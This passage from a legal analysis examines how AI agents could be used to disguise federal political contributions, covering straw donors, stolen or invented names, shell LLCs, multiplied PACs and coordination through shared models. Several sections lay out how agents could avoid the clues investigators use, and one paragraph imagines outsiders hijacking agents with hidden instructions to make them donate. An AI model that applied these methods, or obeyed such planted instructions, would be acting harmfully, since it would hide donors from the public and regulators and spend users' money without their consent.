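Lewicki and Shklovsky say that these reasons added two conditions, immediacy and control, that Congress did not write into the ban. A footnote described a straw donor arrangement as one in which A gives money to B intending that B "immediately" pass it to C. On control, the three commissioners wrote, "We require this evidence of control". Lewicki and Shklovsky reply that the FEC has pursued cases without either. In one settlement, an intermediary made the contribution two months after getting the money. In another matter, a company repaid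 contributions that were up to a year old. The American Conservative Union, a large and long-established organisation unlikely to be under a donor's control, settled a case in 2017 over its part in a conduit contribution.

The FEC denies that the commissioners imposed either condition, and does not defend them. It argues that the footnote only gave an example and quoted the 2023 statement, which says a few lines later that repaying a donor also counts. It says that "control" meant only evidence that the contributors gave "at the direction of another". On its reading, the source need not own the conduit, which can be an independent organisation. In its reply, the FEC adds that the commissioners never ruled out that a suggestion alone could count as direction, and that Lewicki and Shklovsky did not allege any reimbursement in their complaint to the agency.

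The two sides are therefore closer on the law than they sound in their briefs. Both accept that advances and reimbursements count, that a delay does not excuse anyone, and that the source need not control the conduit completely. They still disagree about what the commissioners meant and, more importantly in practice, how much evidence of direction a complainant needs before the FEC will investigate. The commissioners said they wanted to screen out conspiracy theories in which a hidden mastermind is behind every transfer between political groups. That worry is reasonable, but a complainant rarely has a copy of the instructions, and an investigation is the usual way to get one.

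The court has not ruled on any of this. On 30 September 2026 it refused to dismiss a different claim, about the standard the commissioners used for "reason to believe", and it is still considering the motions on the conduit test, according to CREW, which is not a neutral source. The FEC's page on the case lists the September opinion as the only decision so far. If Lewicki and Shklovsky win, the FEC will have 30 days to comply. If it does not, they may sue the alleged violators themselves. They may have to, since the FEC's *Week of August 24* (2026) reports that the agency had just told the same court, in another case, that it lacked a quorum.

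If the court or a later commission adopted either of the two disputed conditions, a principal could set up an agent to stay outside the ban. Software can wait six weeks before passing on a payment, and it can vary the wait for each recipient. It can also deal with hundreds of strangers who are free to keep the money and do nothing, so that nobody could say the principal controlled them. As the law stands, a principal who relied on either condition would be taking a considerable risk.

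### Paying in the principal's own name

Suppose again that a principal has 100 agents and $350,000 to spend on one candidate. The principal tells an agent to give $3,500 from the principal's bank account and to put the principal's name on the form. This is lawful if the principal is an eligible donor, because the person named on the form supplied the money. Under section 30122, using an agent to make the gift is no different from using a web browser.

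The other 99 agents do not raise the person's contribution limit. Federal law counts everything a person gives to a candidate "directly or indirectly", so a second $3,500 for the same election would exceed the limit even if it were given in the right name, though in that case it would not violate the ban on false names.

It makes no difference if the agent chooses the candidates. A principal might ask for gifts to the ten candidates with the best record on housing and never look at the list. If a human intermediary had that much control over the choice, the gifts would count against the intermediary's limit as well as the principal's. Software has no contribution limit of its own, so the gifts presumably count only against the principal's.

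The company that provides the agent might have duties if it receives the principal's money and forwards it to the campaign. The regulation on lawful conduits applies to any "person" who receives and forwards an earmarked gift, which includes a company. Whether the regulation covers a particular payment service would depend on how the service works, but this question doesn't arise if the agent pays directly from the principal's own account.

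### Recruiting and repaying real people

Suppose that the agents find 100 people online, ask each to give the candidate $3,500, and send each of them $3,600, which includes a $100 fee. The principal orders this and pays the full $360,000. Of the five cases, this is the clearest violation. The principal solicited and financed the gifts, as in *O'Donnell*, and the recruits knowingly let their names be used. The campaign has not broken the ban unless it knew about the arrangement.

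Disguising the payments would not help much, whether the agents called the money a gift, as Whittemore did, or paid people to take a two-minute online survey. Paying before or after the contribution would make little difference, and neither would paying in gift cards, because the law covers "anything of value". The ban depends on whether the principal's money financed the contribution and whether somebody asked or hinted that it should.

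A principal could also try to blame the agent for the idea. In *United States v. Hsia*, a 1999 case in the appeals court in Washington, an intermediary had approached both the sources of the money and the people who passed it on. Lewicki and Shklovsky point out that the court still treated the arrangement as a conduit scheme, although the sources had not started it. By the same reasoning, a principal who approves a plan that an agent proposed is no better off than one who thought of it. A principal who never heard of the plan is in a different and more difficult position.

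It is unclear whether the ban applies when an agent promises to repay the recruits but doesn't, either because it malfunctions or because the principal cheats them. *O'Donnell* supports both answers. In one passage the court said that a donor who promises reimbursement breaks the law "at the moment the contribution arrives", but its main holding describes a donor who promises to repay and does. Unpaid recruits would have spent their own money, and would understandably be reluctant to sue for repayment.

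### Stolen and invented names

In the third case, the agents fill in 100 forms without recruiting anyone, using real people's names and addresses from a leaked database, and pay with the principal's money. This is the regulation's false-name example, and the principal has violated the ban. The people whose names were used have done nothing wrong. It doesn't matter that agents typed the names, because the money still comes from the principal and the names are still false.

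The ban almost certainly covers invented names too, though less directly. The statute forbids giving in the name of "another person", and a principal charged with giving in an invented name could argue that no such person exists. Courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The regulation doesn't settle the matter, because its example also involves attributing the gift to another person.

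The ban probably covers gifts made in an invented name as well as a borrowed one. Both hide the payer from the public equally well, so it would be odd if Congress had banned only borrowed names. The ordinary meaning of "in the name of another person" also seems wide enough to include a fictitious person, since someone who signs a cheque with an invented name is still passing as somebody else. This is a prediction, though a fairly safe one, as none of the appeals court cases that the parties rely on in *Lewicki* was decided on the basis that a donor did not exist.

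A principal who won that argument would still exceed the contribution limit, because all 100 gifts would be the principal's own and their $350,000 total is a hundred times the limit. The campaign's reports would also be false. *Kanchanalak* concerned charges of causing false reports, and the appeals court reinstated charges that a lower court had dismissed before trial.

### Listing the agent as the donor

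The law is least prepared for the fourth case, which sounds more far-fetched than the others. The principal gives each agent a payment account, and each agent enters its own name on the form. The campaign's records then show $3,500 from "Atlas-1", $3,500 from "Atlas-2" and so on.

It is doubtful whether this breaks Section 30122. If an agent is not a person, then on a literal reading the principal has not given in the name of another person. A court could still treat "Atlas-1" as an alias, much like an invented human name, because the principal has hidden behind a name that isn't the principal's, which the ban is meant to prevent. But this would be harder than with an invented human name, which is meant to make readers think there is another person, as "Atlas-1" may not be. A principal who gave the agents more ordinary names, such as Anna Atlas, would weaken this defence and be back in the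 third case.

If a court did decide that an agent is a person, it could more easily find that the gifts violate the ban. The agent would be giving money that somebody else had provided, without disclosing the source, which is the regulation's example of a conduit contribution. A principal who wants to escape the ban therefore has to argue that the agent is not a person, but then the contribution can only be the principal's own.

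The doubt about Section 30122 matters less than it seems for gifts to candidates, because all 100 gifts count against the principal's limit whatever name is on them, and 99 are therefore excessive. But a super PAC may take unlimited sums, so the only wrong in that case is the missing name. If the ban does not apply, the case would have to rest on the reporting rules, which require the committee to identify the person who gave the money. A form from "Atlas-1" with no occupation or employer ought at least to prompt the committee to ask. If the committee never asks, and nobody else connects Atlas-1 to its principal, the public will not learn who gave the money.

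A gift made through an agent is harmless if the form says that Jane Doe gave the money by means of Atlas-1 and the campaign reports Doe as the donor, because nothing is hidden. The case is harder if an agent has earned the money itself, say by selling small programs, and chooses to donate it. Software has no recognised right to own property, so the money presumably belongs to whoever operates the agent, and that person should be named as the donor. If nobody admits to operating the agent, there would be no one to whom the contribution could be attributed.

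### Many users and one organiser

In the last case, an advocacy group recommends a candidate to 1,000 people's agents. The users have told their agents to follow the group's recommendations and to spend up to a certain amount. Each agent gives its user's money in that user's name, so no false name appears.

The gifts are lawful if the users are eligible donors who stay within their limits, because each user is the true source of the gift that bears their name. The group prompted all the gifts, but campaigns and advocacy groups prompt people to give every day. If every user gave the maximum, the candidate would get $3.5 million from a single message, and none of it would count against the group's limit.

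The users' agents did give "at the direction of another", a phrase central to *Lewicki*, but direction is only half of the test. The three commissioners' 2023 statement, which the FEC relies on, requires that the same person both solicit the gift and advance or reimburse the money. Here the group solicits the gifts, but the users provide the money.

Lewicki and Shklovsky quote a broader description from a 1989 FEC notice, which says the true source is anyone who initiates, instigates or takes a significant part in a scheme to make a contribution. Taken alone, that might include an organiser who spent nothing, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for this purpose. The notice probably explains the rule on helpers that Benson struck down, which dates from the same year, and the regulation's own example defines the true contributor as the person who provided the money.

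If the group offers users a $50 subscription credit for every $50 their agents donate, however, it has probably made the contributions in its users' names, because the credit is a thing of value and the offer is a promise to reimburse. A smaller reward, such as a badge or a mug, would be much less likely to count as repayment, though no rule in these cases sets an exact limit.

If the money passes through the group's account to the candidate, the group must report every gift, however small, as any lawful conduit must. The FEC reported that a federal court in Texas recently dismissed *McDonald v. FEC*, a challenge to that requirement. If the group also chooses the candidate, rather than just recommending one, the gifts may count against its own limit too.

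Users may also not have consented to a gift. Someone who told an agent to "support good causes" may not have meant a Senate campaign. If an outsider hijacked agents with hidden instructions and made them donate, the name on each gift would match the bank account it came from, but the users would not have decided to give. The ban would cover this if the hijacker is treated as having stolen the money and then given it in the victims' names. If the money is treated as belonging to the users throughout, the hijacker committed theft but made no conduit contribution. Both readings are equally possible, and no court has had to choose between them.

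If the 1,000 people genuinely consent, the group has persuaded them to give, or at least to let it influence what their AI agents give. The contribution limits were never designed to stop that, and the law treats the result as 1,000 separate decisions.

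## When does the law treat several companies or committees as one?

A principal who cannot find a hundred people willing to lend their names might use a hundred companies or political committees instead. An AI agent can fill in most of the registration forms, and the principal does not have to recruit or repay anyone.

Three sets of rules limit how far one principal can multiply its influence through several companies or committees. Attribution rules assign a company's contribution to its owners. Affiliation rules make committees under common control share one contribution limit. Coordination rules treat an outside group's advertising as a contribution to a campaign if the group and the campaign planned it together. The FEC wrote all of these rules for organisations run by people, so this section's claims about AI agents are inferences.

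### Whose money is an LLC's contribution?

Most of the disputed companies are limited liability companies (LLCs), which are cheap to form and may have a single owner. How the FEC treats an LLC's gift depends on how the company is taxed. If the LLC has one human owner and has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation, the gift counts as the owner's. If it is taxed as a partnership, the gift counts against both the company's limit and its partners' limits, usually divided among the partners in proportion to their shares of the profits. If it has chosen to be taxed as a corporation (a "corporate LLC"), the gift is the company's own.

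A principal cannot give a candidate more money by going through wholly owned LLCs. If an agent forms 100 of them and each gives the candidate $3,500, all 100 gifts count as the principal's and 99 are excessive. Corporate LLCs may not give to a candidate at all. Partnerships hardly help, because a principal with a 99 per cent share in each would use up $3,465 of the $3,500 limit on the first gift. The principal could transfer most of each partnership to someone else, but would then need a different person for each one.

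For gifts to super PACs, the attribution rules affect only whose name is reported. In April 2022 four of the six FEC commissioners confirmed that the rules apply to these gifts, according to the LobbyComply Blog. A super PAC that takes $1 million from a one-owner LLC must therefore report the owner, unless the LLC is taxed as a corporation, in which case it reports only the company. This gives a principal who wants to stay anonymous a reason to choose corporate tax treatment, and the straw donor ban is the only obstacle to doing so.

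A committee that receives a gift from an LLC has to report it, but seldom knows how the LLC is taxed. To handle the resulting mistakes, four FEC commissioners announced in September 2024 that they would ordinarily pursue a one-owner or partnership LLC that failed to explain whose gift it was, but excuse it if it supplied the information within 30 days. They would dismiss complaints against committees that had made their best efforts to get that information. They wanted rules that did not depend on anyone's intentions. They kept the straw donor ban for corporate LLCs that mask the true contributor.

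This policy is lenient toward people who make honest mistakes, but it could also help a principal with many agents. The agents could leave the owner's name off a hundred forms and supply it promptly to any committee that asked. Each omission would look like a clerical error unless somebody noticed that the same person owned all the companies, in which case the omissions would look planned.

Even with one company, officials can disagree about whether a contribution was deliberately made in another's name or attributed incorrectly by mistake. In a case about Montcalm LLC, the FEC's lawyers saw a conspiracy to give in another's name. Dickerson and Trainor, in *Statement of Reasons*, saw a "technical attribution error" that the super PAC had taken care to correct. The FEC dismissed the allegations.

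### When is a company a straw donor?

In the best-known case, Edward Conard wanted to support Mitt Romney's presidential campaign in 2011 but feared that publicity would endanger his family. According to Petersen, Hunter and Goodman's *Statement of Reasons*, he asked lawyers whether he could create a company solely to make the gift. They told him that he could, but warned that the FEC might attribute the gift to him. Their research omitted an important issue, the ban on giving in another person's name.

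Conard authorised the formation of W Spann LLC in March 2011. On 28 April he authorised its gift to Restore Our Future, a super PAC supporting Romney, and the company dissolved in May. When reporters took an interest, he admitted forming and funding the company and asked the super PAC to correct its report.

The company was plainly a shell, but the commissioners split three to three and dismissed the case in 2016. Petersen, Hunter and Goodman, who voted against pursuing it, accepted that a company can be a straw donor. They argued that the question was new, because corporations could not make such gifts before 2010, and that it would be unfair to punish people who had no notice of the answer.

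For later cases, they proposed to ask whether someone had "intentionally funneled" money through the company to evade the reporting rules. Without direct evidence of this purpose, they would check whether the company had business revenue, investment income or genuine capital, and whether it existed only to make political contributions. Under the other three commissioners' simpler test, the report should name the individual who supplied the money if the LLC merely passed it on at that person's direction.

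The two tests can give different answers. Steven Lund founded Eli Publishing in 1997, and by 2012 it had published one book. The company gave Restore Our Future $1 million in March 2011. Lund told reporters that he had given through the company for its "accounting advantages" and was not trying to hide. If the money was really his, he would be the donor under the simpler test. Under the purpose test he might not be, because his stated reason was accounting rather than evading disclosure.

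The purpose test can also lead officials to rely on how open the owner seems, even though an owner who is frank about the company may still conceal who put money into it. The musician Pras Michel kept his assets in SPM Holdings, which gave $875,000 to a committee called Black Men Vote in 2012. The FEC's lawyers recommended finding no violation, partly because he readily acknowledged directing the gifts. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged him with conspiring to hide foreign and conduit contributions in the 2012 election. Campaign Legal Center and Democracy 21 (2019) cite the indictment in a court brief.

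Campaign Legal Center and Democracy 21, another reform group, wrote that brief to challenge the 2016 dismissals. W Spann was no longer at issue by then, presumably because the public already knew who had paid. The remaining complaints concerned Eli Publishing, the related company F8, and Specialty Investments Group. Specialty Investments Group was formed in September 2012, and by 1 November it and a subsidiary had given a super PAC about $12 million. The challengers argued that the donors had fair notice because the ban had always covered corporations.

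They lost in the district court in 2018 and in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2020. The appeals court held that the FEC had acted reasonably in dismissing the cases, but it also agreed that the straw donor ban applies to closely held corporations and corporate LLCs. FEC commissioners later dismissed more cases for lack of notice because the gifts predated 1 April 2016, the date of the first statement. Someone who forms a company today can no longer use that excuse.

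The FEC did act against Tomfoolery LLC. The agency's file, *MUR 7903 (Tomfoolery, LLC, et al.)* (2022), shows that the company gave $50,000 and then $25,000 in February 2020 to Lone Star Forward, a super PAC backing a Senate candidate in Texas. The company did not have enough money for either gift, so its sole owner, Thomas Chavez, had to move money into it on the day of each one. He had told a financial firm by email that he would like to use an LLC, adding "if i need to be named, so be it".

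Chavez argued that the email showed he had not wilfully hidden anything. He also pointed out that Tomfoolery dated from 2017 and paid expenses for a music project. The FEC replied that a company with a history and real business can still be a straw donor, and that correcting the report after a complaint did not change who had supplied the money. Chavez and the company settled for a $25,000 fine. Under the September 2024 policy, the commissioners might have treated the same facts as an attribution mistake, unless Tomfoolery was a corporate LLC.

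A conduit can be an active organisation rather than a shell company. CREW (2017) describes a contribution that a super PAC called Now or Never reported as coming from the American Conservative Union (ACU), the well-known organisation whose settlement the plaintiffs cite in *Lewicki*. The FEC's lawyers found that an unknown source had supplied the money, which passed through a company called Government Integrity LLC and then through the ACU. Because the ACU had plenty of activity of its own, a search for inactive companies would have missed it, and investigators had to trace the money instead.

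### Companies that agents form and run

Outsiders looking for straw donors usually start with a company's age. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Straw Donor Scheme Funnels Over $2.5 Million to Six Federal Committees*, Ardleigh Impact Corporation registered in Delaware in late October 2023, began giving the following February, and eventually gave $2,575,000 to six committees. The complainants found no website or commercial activity, and the company's address was a house linked to a super PAC.

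The Campaign Legal Center's *Straw Donor Schemes Are Already Undermining Transparency in the 2024 Election* describes an even younger company, Head East LLC, which gave $150,000 to a super PAC 15 days after registering in North Dakota. In both cases the group alleges that someone else must have supplied the money, which is a reasonable but unproven inference.

An AI agent could avoid leaving these clues. It could register companies a year or two early, build each one a website, find it a few customers and move money in gradually. The gifts would still be illegal if the companies were passing on the principal's money, as the Tomfoolery decision makes fairly clear. But if Ardleigh had been three years old and selling something, Campaign Legal Center would have had much less reason to suspect it. An investigator who obtained the principal's instructions to the agent would have the equivalent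 of Chavez's email.

Companies that earn their own money are a harder problem. A principal might own 100 small corporations and have an agent run each one as a real business selling translations or software. If each gives $20,000 of its profits to the same super PAC, the super PAC reports $2 million from 100 corporate donors. Each company has revenue and a purpose besides politics, so under the 2016 test it is probably the true source of its gift. Nobody would have to disclose to the public that one person owns them all.

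Rich people could always have done this, but running 100 real businesses takes a lot of work, and most people with $2 million to give would rather donate it directly. Capable agents could reduce that work considerably. The principal would be at risk if messages showed that the companies existed mainly to disguise the gifts. Otherwise, this may well be a lawful way for one donor to appear to be 100 separate donors.

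### What company records show

State company registers often don't list the owners. Tomfoolery's certificate of formation was signed "Tom Chavez", but the complainants found three active companies named Tomfoolery, in New York, Delaware and Wyoming, and could not tell which one had given the money. Head East's address was the office of its registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers for many companies. The registration date is often the most useful information in the public file.

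Congress tried to give investigators more information through the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, who owned and controlled them. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies under an interim rule. In August 2026 the Treasury announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information it already held about Americans (U.S. Treasury Department, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The final rule took effect on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*).

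Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners to FinCEN, but a Delaware company does not have to report any owner, even if it belongs entirely to a foreign national, who may not lawfully contribute to an American election. *Attorney General Ellison sues to block Trump Administration's gift to fraudsters* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that 99.9 per cent of businesses are now exempt.

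Minnesota is one of 20 states that, together with the District of Columbia, sued on 27 October to restore the requirement and stop the deletion. The exemption remains in force while the case proceeds, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Even if the states win, the Supreme Court could strike down the law itself. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reported in June that more than two dozen Republican attorneys general have asked the Court to hear a challenge to the law's constitutionality.

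The exemption matters less to voters than to investigators, because the public could never search FinCEN's register. Even without the exemption, a reader of campaign reports could not have used the register to find out who was behind Ardleigh. Law enforcement agencies could have found a name to start from, and they might have seen that 100 apparently separate companies had the same owner.

### When do committees share a limit?

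Political committees offer another way to multiply a donor's contribution limit. A person may give $5,000 a year to an ordinary PAC, and a new PAC may give a candidate $3,500 per election. If an agent registered 100 PACs and the law treated them as independent, the principal could put $3,500 into each and get $350,000 to one candidate.

The affiliation rule prevents this. Committees that the same person or group establishes, finances, maintains or controls share a single limit, both on what they give and on what they receive. The 100 PACs could therefore give the candidate only $3,500 between them. Another FEC rule, 11 C.F.R. 110.1(h), blocks the scheme by barring a candidate's donors from giving to a PAC when they know that a substantial part of their money will go to that candidate, or when they keep control of the money.

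Some committees are affiliated automatically, such as those of a parent company and its subsidiary. For others, the FEC weighs the circumstantial factors listed in 11 C.F.R. 100.5(g), none of which is decisive alone. It considers whether one organisation can direct another's decisions or hire and dismiss its officers, whether one helped set up the other or provides much of its money, and whether they share officers, staff or members. Similar patterns of contributions or contributors can also count if they suggest a formal or continuing relationship.

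If a principal had an agent set up and fund 100 PACs, the PACs would show most of these signs, and the law would clearly treat them as one. It would be harder to discover that one principal was behind them. The agent could give each PAC its own address, bank and website, and could vary which other candidates each one supported so that their public reports looked different. It would still have to name a treasurer for each PAC, because a committee may not accept or spend money without one. One person could serve as treasurer for all 100, but that would be weak evidence of common control because so many honest PACs share professional treasurers.

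The FEC could also make the opposite mistake and treat unrelated committees as affiliated. Two PACs with no ties to each other might ask the same AI model which candidates to support and get nearly identical lists. Their similar pattern of contributions would come from shared software rather than a relationship between the committees, so without other evidence, the FEC should not treat them as affiliated.

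Super PACs have no contribution limit to share, but they must still list their affiliates when they register. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* on the Senate Leadership Fund concerns large committees that put money into others with names such as Peachtree PAC and Carolina Blue. The agency's lawyers recommended pursuing eight of the recipients and dismissing the allegations against the rest. A Georgia voter who saw an advertisement by Peachtree PAC could not have known from its name that a national super PAC funded it. A principal with AI agents to do the paperwork could have a local-sounding committee in each of the 435 House districts. This would be lawful if the committees disclosed their affiliation and the source of their money.

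### When is outside spending a contribution?

The coordination rules do not stop these committees from planning with one another. A principal's hundred super PACs may divide up the states, share polling and run the same advertisements, as long as none of them plans its spending with a candidate or party.

Under 11 C.F.R. 109.21 (eCFR, *What is a “coordinated communication”?*), an advertisement is coordinated with a campaign if it meets all three of a payment test, a content test and a conduct test.

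An advertisement meets the payment test if someone other than the campaign pays for at least part of it. The content test covers advertisements that urge people to vote for or against a candidate, or that republish the campaign's own material. It also covers advertisements that merely mention a House or Senate candidate, if they appear in that candidate's state or district within 90 days of an election. For presidential candidates, the period runs from 120 days before a state's primary to the general election.

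Most of the content test applies only to "public communications", which include broadcast and newspaper advertisements, mass mailings, phone banks and paid online advertising, but generally not emails or free social media posts. Much of what AI agents can do most cheaply is therefore outside the test. A campaign could ask a friendly group's agents to post in its favour all day without the posts being coordinated communications. The cost of running the agents might still count as coordinated, because the general definition in eCFR's *What does “coordinated” mean?* covers anything made "in cooperation, consultation or concert with" a campaign.

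The conduct test requires some contact or transfer of information between the campaign and the payer, but not an agreement. An advertisement meets the test if the campaign requested or suggested it, agreed when the payer suggested it, or was materially involved in choosing its audience, content or timing. It also meets the test if the two had a substantial discussion in which the payer learned about the campaign's plans or needs. Two further standards cover vendors and former staff who carry information from the campaign to the payer.

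None of these standards, except the one covering requests or suggestions, applies if the important information came from a public source, so campaigns post video footage and notes on their preferred message on their websites, where super PACs can find them. A human consultant might check such a page once a day, but an agent could check it every minute and have an advertisement ready soon after it changed, without anyone at the super PAC speaking to the campaign.

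Campaign chatbots are a riskier source. A campaign can answer questions about its policies without the answers counting as coordination, but this protection doesn't cover answers about its plans, projects, activities or needs. If a campaign's chatbot told a super PAC's agent that the campaign couldn't afford ads in Tucson, and the super PAC then bought ads there, the exchange might count as a substantial discussion. The campaign could plausibly reply that the chatbot was a public source because it would have told anyone who asked.

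These rules define "agent" narrowly, as a person with actual authority, express or implied, to do such things as request an advertisement on a campaign's behalf, according to FindLaw's copy of the definition. After a hearing in 2005, the FEC decided not to add apparent authority, which exists when a campaign's behaviour leads outsiders to believe that someone speaks for it.

An AI agent is almost certainly not a person, so it isn't an "agent" in this sense. If a campaign tells its software to ask a super PAC for advertisements, the request should still count as the campaign's own. The law has a gap when a chatbot makes a request that nobody told it to make. A volunteer who did that would lack actual authority, and the campaign would presumably argue that its chatbot did too.

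### Can a campaign and a super PAC use the same AI provider?

Several companies or committees can use the same AI provider, although the provider might then be a common vendor. The common-vendor rule has three conditions, and a shared provider will usually not meet the last one.

First, the payer must hire a commercial vendor to create, produce or distribute the advertisement. A company that sells access to an AI model is probably a commercial vendor, and a super PAC that uses the model to write a script has arguably hired the company to create the advertisement.

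The vendor must also have provided the campaign with one of nine listed services in the previous 120 days, such as media strategy, choosing audiences, polling, fundraising or developing the content of advertisements. If the campaign only used a general chatbot to tidy up its scripts, the chatbot's provider could say that the campaign wrote them itself, using the chatbot much as it might use a word processor. That argument would be weak if the provider's agent planned the campaign's media budget and bought its advertising slots.

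Finally, the vendor must use or pass on information about the campaign's plans or needs, or information it used in serving the campaign, and that information must matter to the advertisement. If the provider keeps its customers' data apart, no information passes between them, so sharing a provider would not by itself meet this condition.

A political consultancy could easily meet the condition if it used one agent, with one memory, for both clients. The agent's memory might include private polling showing that the campaign was losing support among older suburban voters, and the agent might then choose them as the audience for the super PAC's advertisement. The rule covers a vendor that "uses" the information as well as one that conveys it, so the condition could be met even if nobody at the super PAC saw the poll. A model trained on the campaign's conversations might also reproduce useful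 information, but proving that this had shaped an advertisement would be much harder.

In the consultancy example, the super PAC would have made an illegal contribution, but under the regulation the campaign would not have received or accepted it. A campaign receives a contribution through a common vendor only if it also made a request, was materially involved or took part in a substantial discussion.

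A vendor can protect its clients with a firewall, which must stop information from flowing between the employees or consultants who serve each side. The vendor must describe the firewall in a written policy and give it to the relevant staff and clients. The firewall offers no protection if specific evidence shows that important information got through anyway. Giving each client's agent its own accounts and memory would probably keep information apart more reliably than a written policy for human staff. But the rule refers to employees and consultants, so a careful vendor would also write the policy.

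### Copies of one model that behave alike

Two copies of a model could also produce something like coordination without exchanging information. In the last week of a race, a campaign and a super PAC might separately ask the same model where to advertise, given what the other would probably do. Working from the same public polls, one copy might advise the campaign to concentrate on the cities, and the other might advise the super PAC to cover the suburbs. If both groups followed the advice, they would divide the work as if they had planned it together.

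This almost certainly isn't coordination under the current rules, which don't require an agreement but do require some request, involvement, discussion or transfer of information. Someone could argue otherwise from the loose phrase "in concert with" in the general definition. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would make independent spending illegal whenever two groups took similar advice.

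The answer changes if the campaign and the super PAC arrange the similarity. If the campaign tells the super PAC which model to use and what to ask it, so that the copies will divide up the work, that conversation could satisfy the conduct test, even if the two never communicate again. If the campaign publishes its instructions to the model for anyone to copy, the super PAC could rely on the public-source exception, though it might still have to show that the published instructions were not a request.

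Similar behaviour may still give an investigator a reason to ask questions, but it is weaker evidence than it used to be. Two groups that buy the same advertising slots on the same day may now be using the same software.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

Until June 2026, federal law also limited how much a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. The limit for a national party committee was between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House candidate and, depending on the state, between $130,600 and $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down these limits by six votes to three and overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld them.

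The main defence of the limits was that a donor could otherwise get round the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving to the party, which would spend the money on the candidate's behalf. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, thought other rules dealt with this adequately. Donors still face limits on gifts to candidates, an earmarked gift to a party counts as a gift to the candidate, and parties must disclose their donors. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that a party could now act as "an alternative checking account for a campaign". She calculated that a donor could give a party up to half a million dollars to pay a candidate's bills, but only $7,000 to the candidate directly.

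The decision does not change the rules for super PACs and nonprofits, as a footnote makes explicit. *NRSC v. FEC*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Hong, Ricciardelli et al., 2026), predicts that parties will become more attractive to donors but that super PACs are unlikely to lose much, partly because national parties cannot accept corporate contributions. Shell corporations are therefore of little use for giving to these parties.

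False individual donors, on the other hand, have become more useful to a principal. A hundred of them could give a national party $44,300 each in a year, or $4.43 million in total, and the party may now spend all of it in consultation with one House candidate. They could give that candidate only $350,000 per election directly. The principal would have less control over money given to the party, since the party decides how to spend it. An instruction to spend it on one candidate would count as earmarking, but the majority held that merely expecting the party to help a particular candidate does not.

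The majority also saw no good reason to doubt that the government could detect large disguised contributions, especially with parties' reports available online. That is plausible when one person gives a very large sum, but less so for 100 gifts of $44,300 from people with no visible connection, because the reports would name the wrong donors. Kavanaugh answered that if enforcement is weak, the executive should enforce the earmarking rules better, and that weak enforcement does not allow Congress to restrict more speech.

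## How are straw donor schemes found and punished?

Justice Kavanaugh's answer to disguised contributions is better enforcement, but someone has to notice the contributions first. According to Inside Political Law, that is usually an insider or an investigator who was looking into something else, though the Justice Department has also found some schemes by reading the reports that committees file with the FEC.

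The record contains only the schemes that were caught, and nobody knows how many straw donors escaped notice, so nobody can judge how risky the practice is from the convictions and settlements. Those cases do show which mistakes led to detection, and a principal with AI agents could avoid some of them.

### The FTX donations

The biggest recent case came out only after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, wanted influence in Washington without his name on every gift. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York counted more than 300 contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, that were unlawful because the money came from a company or the named donor was a straw donor (*Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*).

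The money went from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, to personal accounts in the names of Bankman-Fried and two executives, Ryan Salame and Nishad Singh, and then to the campaigns, according to a prosecution memo quoted by Courthouse News. Some of it belonged to FTX's customers. Salame's name appeared on more than $20 million in donations to Republicans, and Singh's on about $9.7 million to Democrats.

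Singh had little to do when donations were made from his bank account. Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried insider Nishad Singh testifies*, describes how political staff asked for donations in a group chat and Salame wired the money. If the sum was large enough, the bank emailed Singh to check that the transfer was genuine. "After some point in time, my role was to click a button," Singh told the court. Political consultants had picked him as the "center-left face of our spending".

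An AI agent with access to Singh's bank account and email could have done both men's jobs. The scheme was nearly automatic, but it still left chat messages, confirmation emails and a spreadsheet that, according to an indictment, tracked more than $100 million in contributions. However, prosecutors were investigating a fraud in which customers had lost their money, and a principal whose business stays solvent may never be investigated as closely.

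### Records of repayment

In an ordinary straw donor scheme, somebody has to pay the donors back, and the payment often leaves a record. Adam Victor, the owner of TransGas Development Systems, had already given Joe Manchin's Senate campaign the legal maximum when he told a business associate to give it another $2,500. The company's repayment cheque was dated one day before the campaign received the gift, according to the 2017 settlement between Victor and the FEC. Victor also had two employees give $2,500 each to Herman Cain's presidential campaign, and the company repaid them by cheque too. One of those cheques was for $5,000, twice the employee's gift.

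Calspan, an aerospace testing company, reimbursed political contributions through its payroll. In 2019 it repaid its chief executive, Peter Sauer, for a $500 contribution with a bonus that included a little extra to cover the tax. In 2022 and 2023 Sauer and another executive, David Meier, had the company repay them and five colleagues a further $14,400, according to FEC lawyers' report on the case. Finance staff have to process such bonuses, so several people who gave nothing knew about the arrangement.

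If the agents recruited real people, there would still be records of the repayments. All 100 payments would trace back to the principal's money, no matter how the agents disguised them, and each recruit would have a record of one payment.

If the agents used stolen or invented names, the principal would have to fund the gifts directly instead of repaying donors. If one card paid for all 100 gifts, the payment processor would see the same card number under 100 different names. Separate accounts would avoid that, but banks have to check the identity of people who open accounts, so the principal would probably have to deceive the banks as well. An investigator could still use bank records to trace the apparently unrelated payers to a single source of money, which campaign reports would not show.

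### Gifts beyond the donor's means

Isabela Herrera gave MAGA Inc. $2.5 million in December 2024 and another $1 million in July 2025. Campaign Legal Center's *Seeking Pardon, Foreign Billionaire Allegedly Funneled Millions to Trump Super PAC* describes a complaint to the FEC alleging that the money came from her father, Julio Herrera Velutini, a Venezuelan citizen who cannot legally contribute to American elections. He was facing federal bribery charges when she made the first gift. In 2025 prosecutors let him plead guilty to a single misdemeanour, and in January 2026 President Trump pardoned him.

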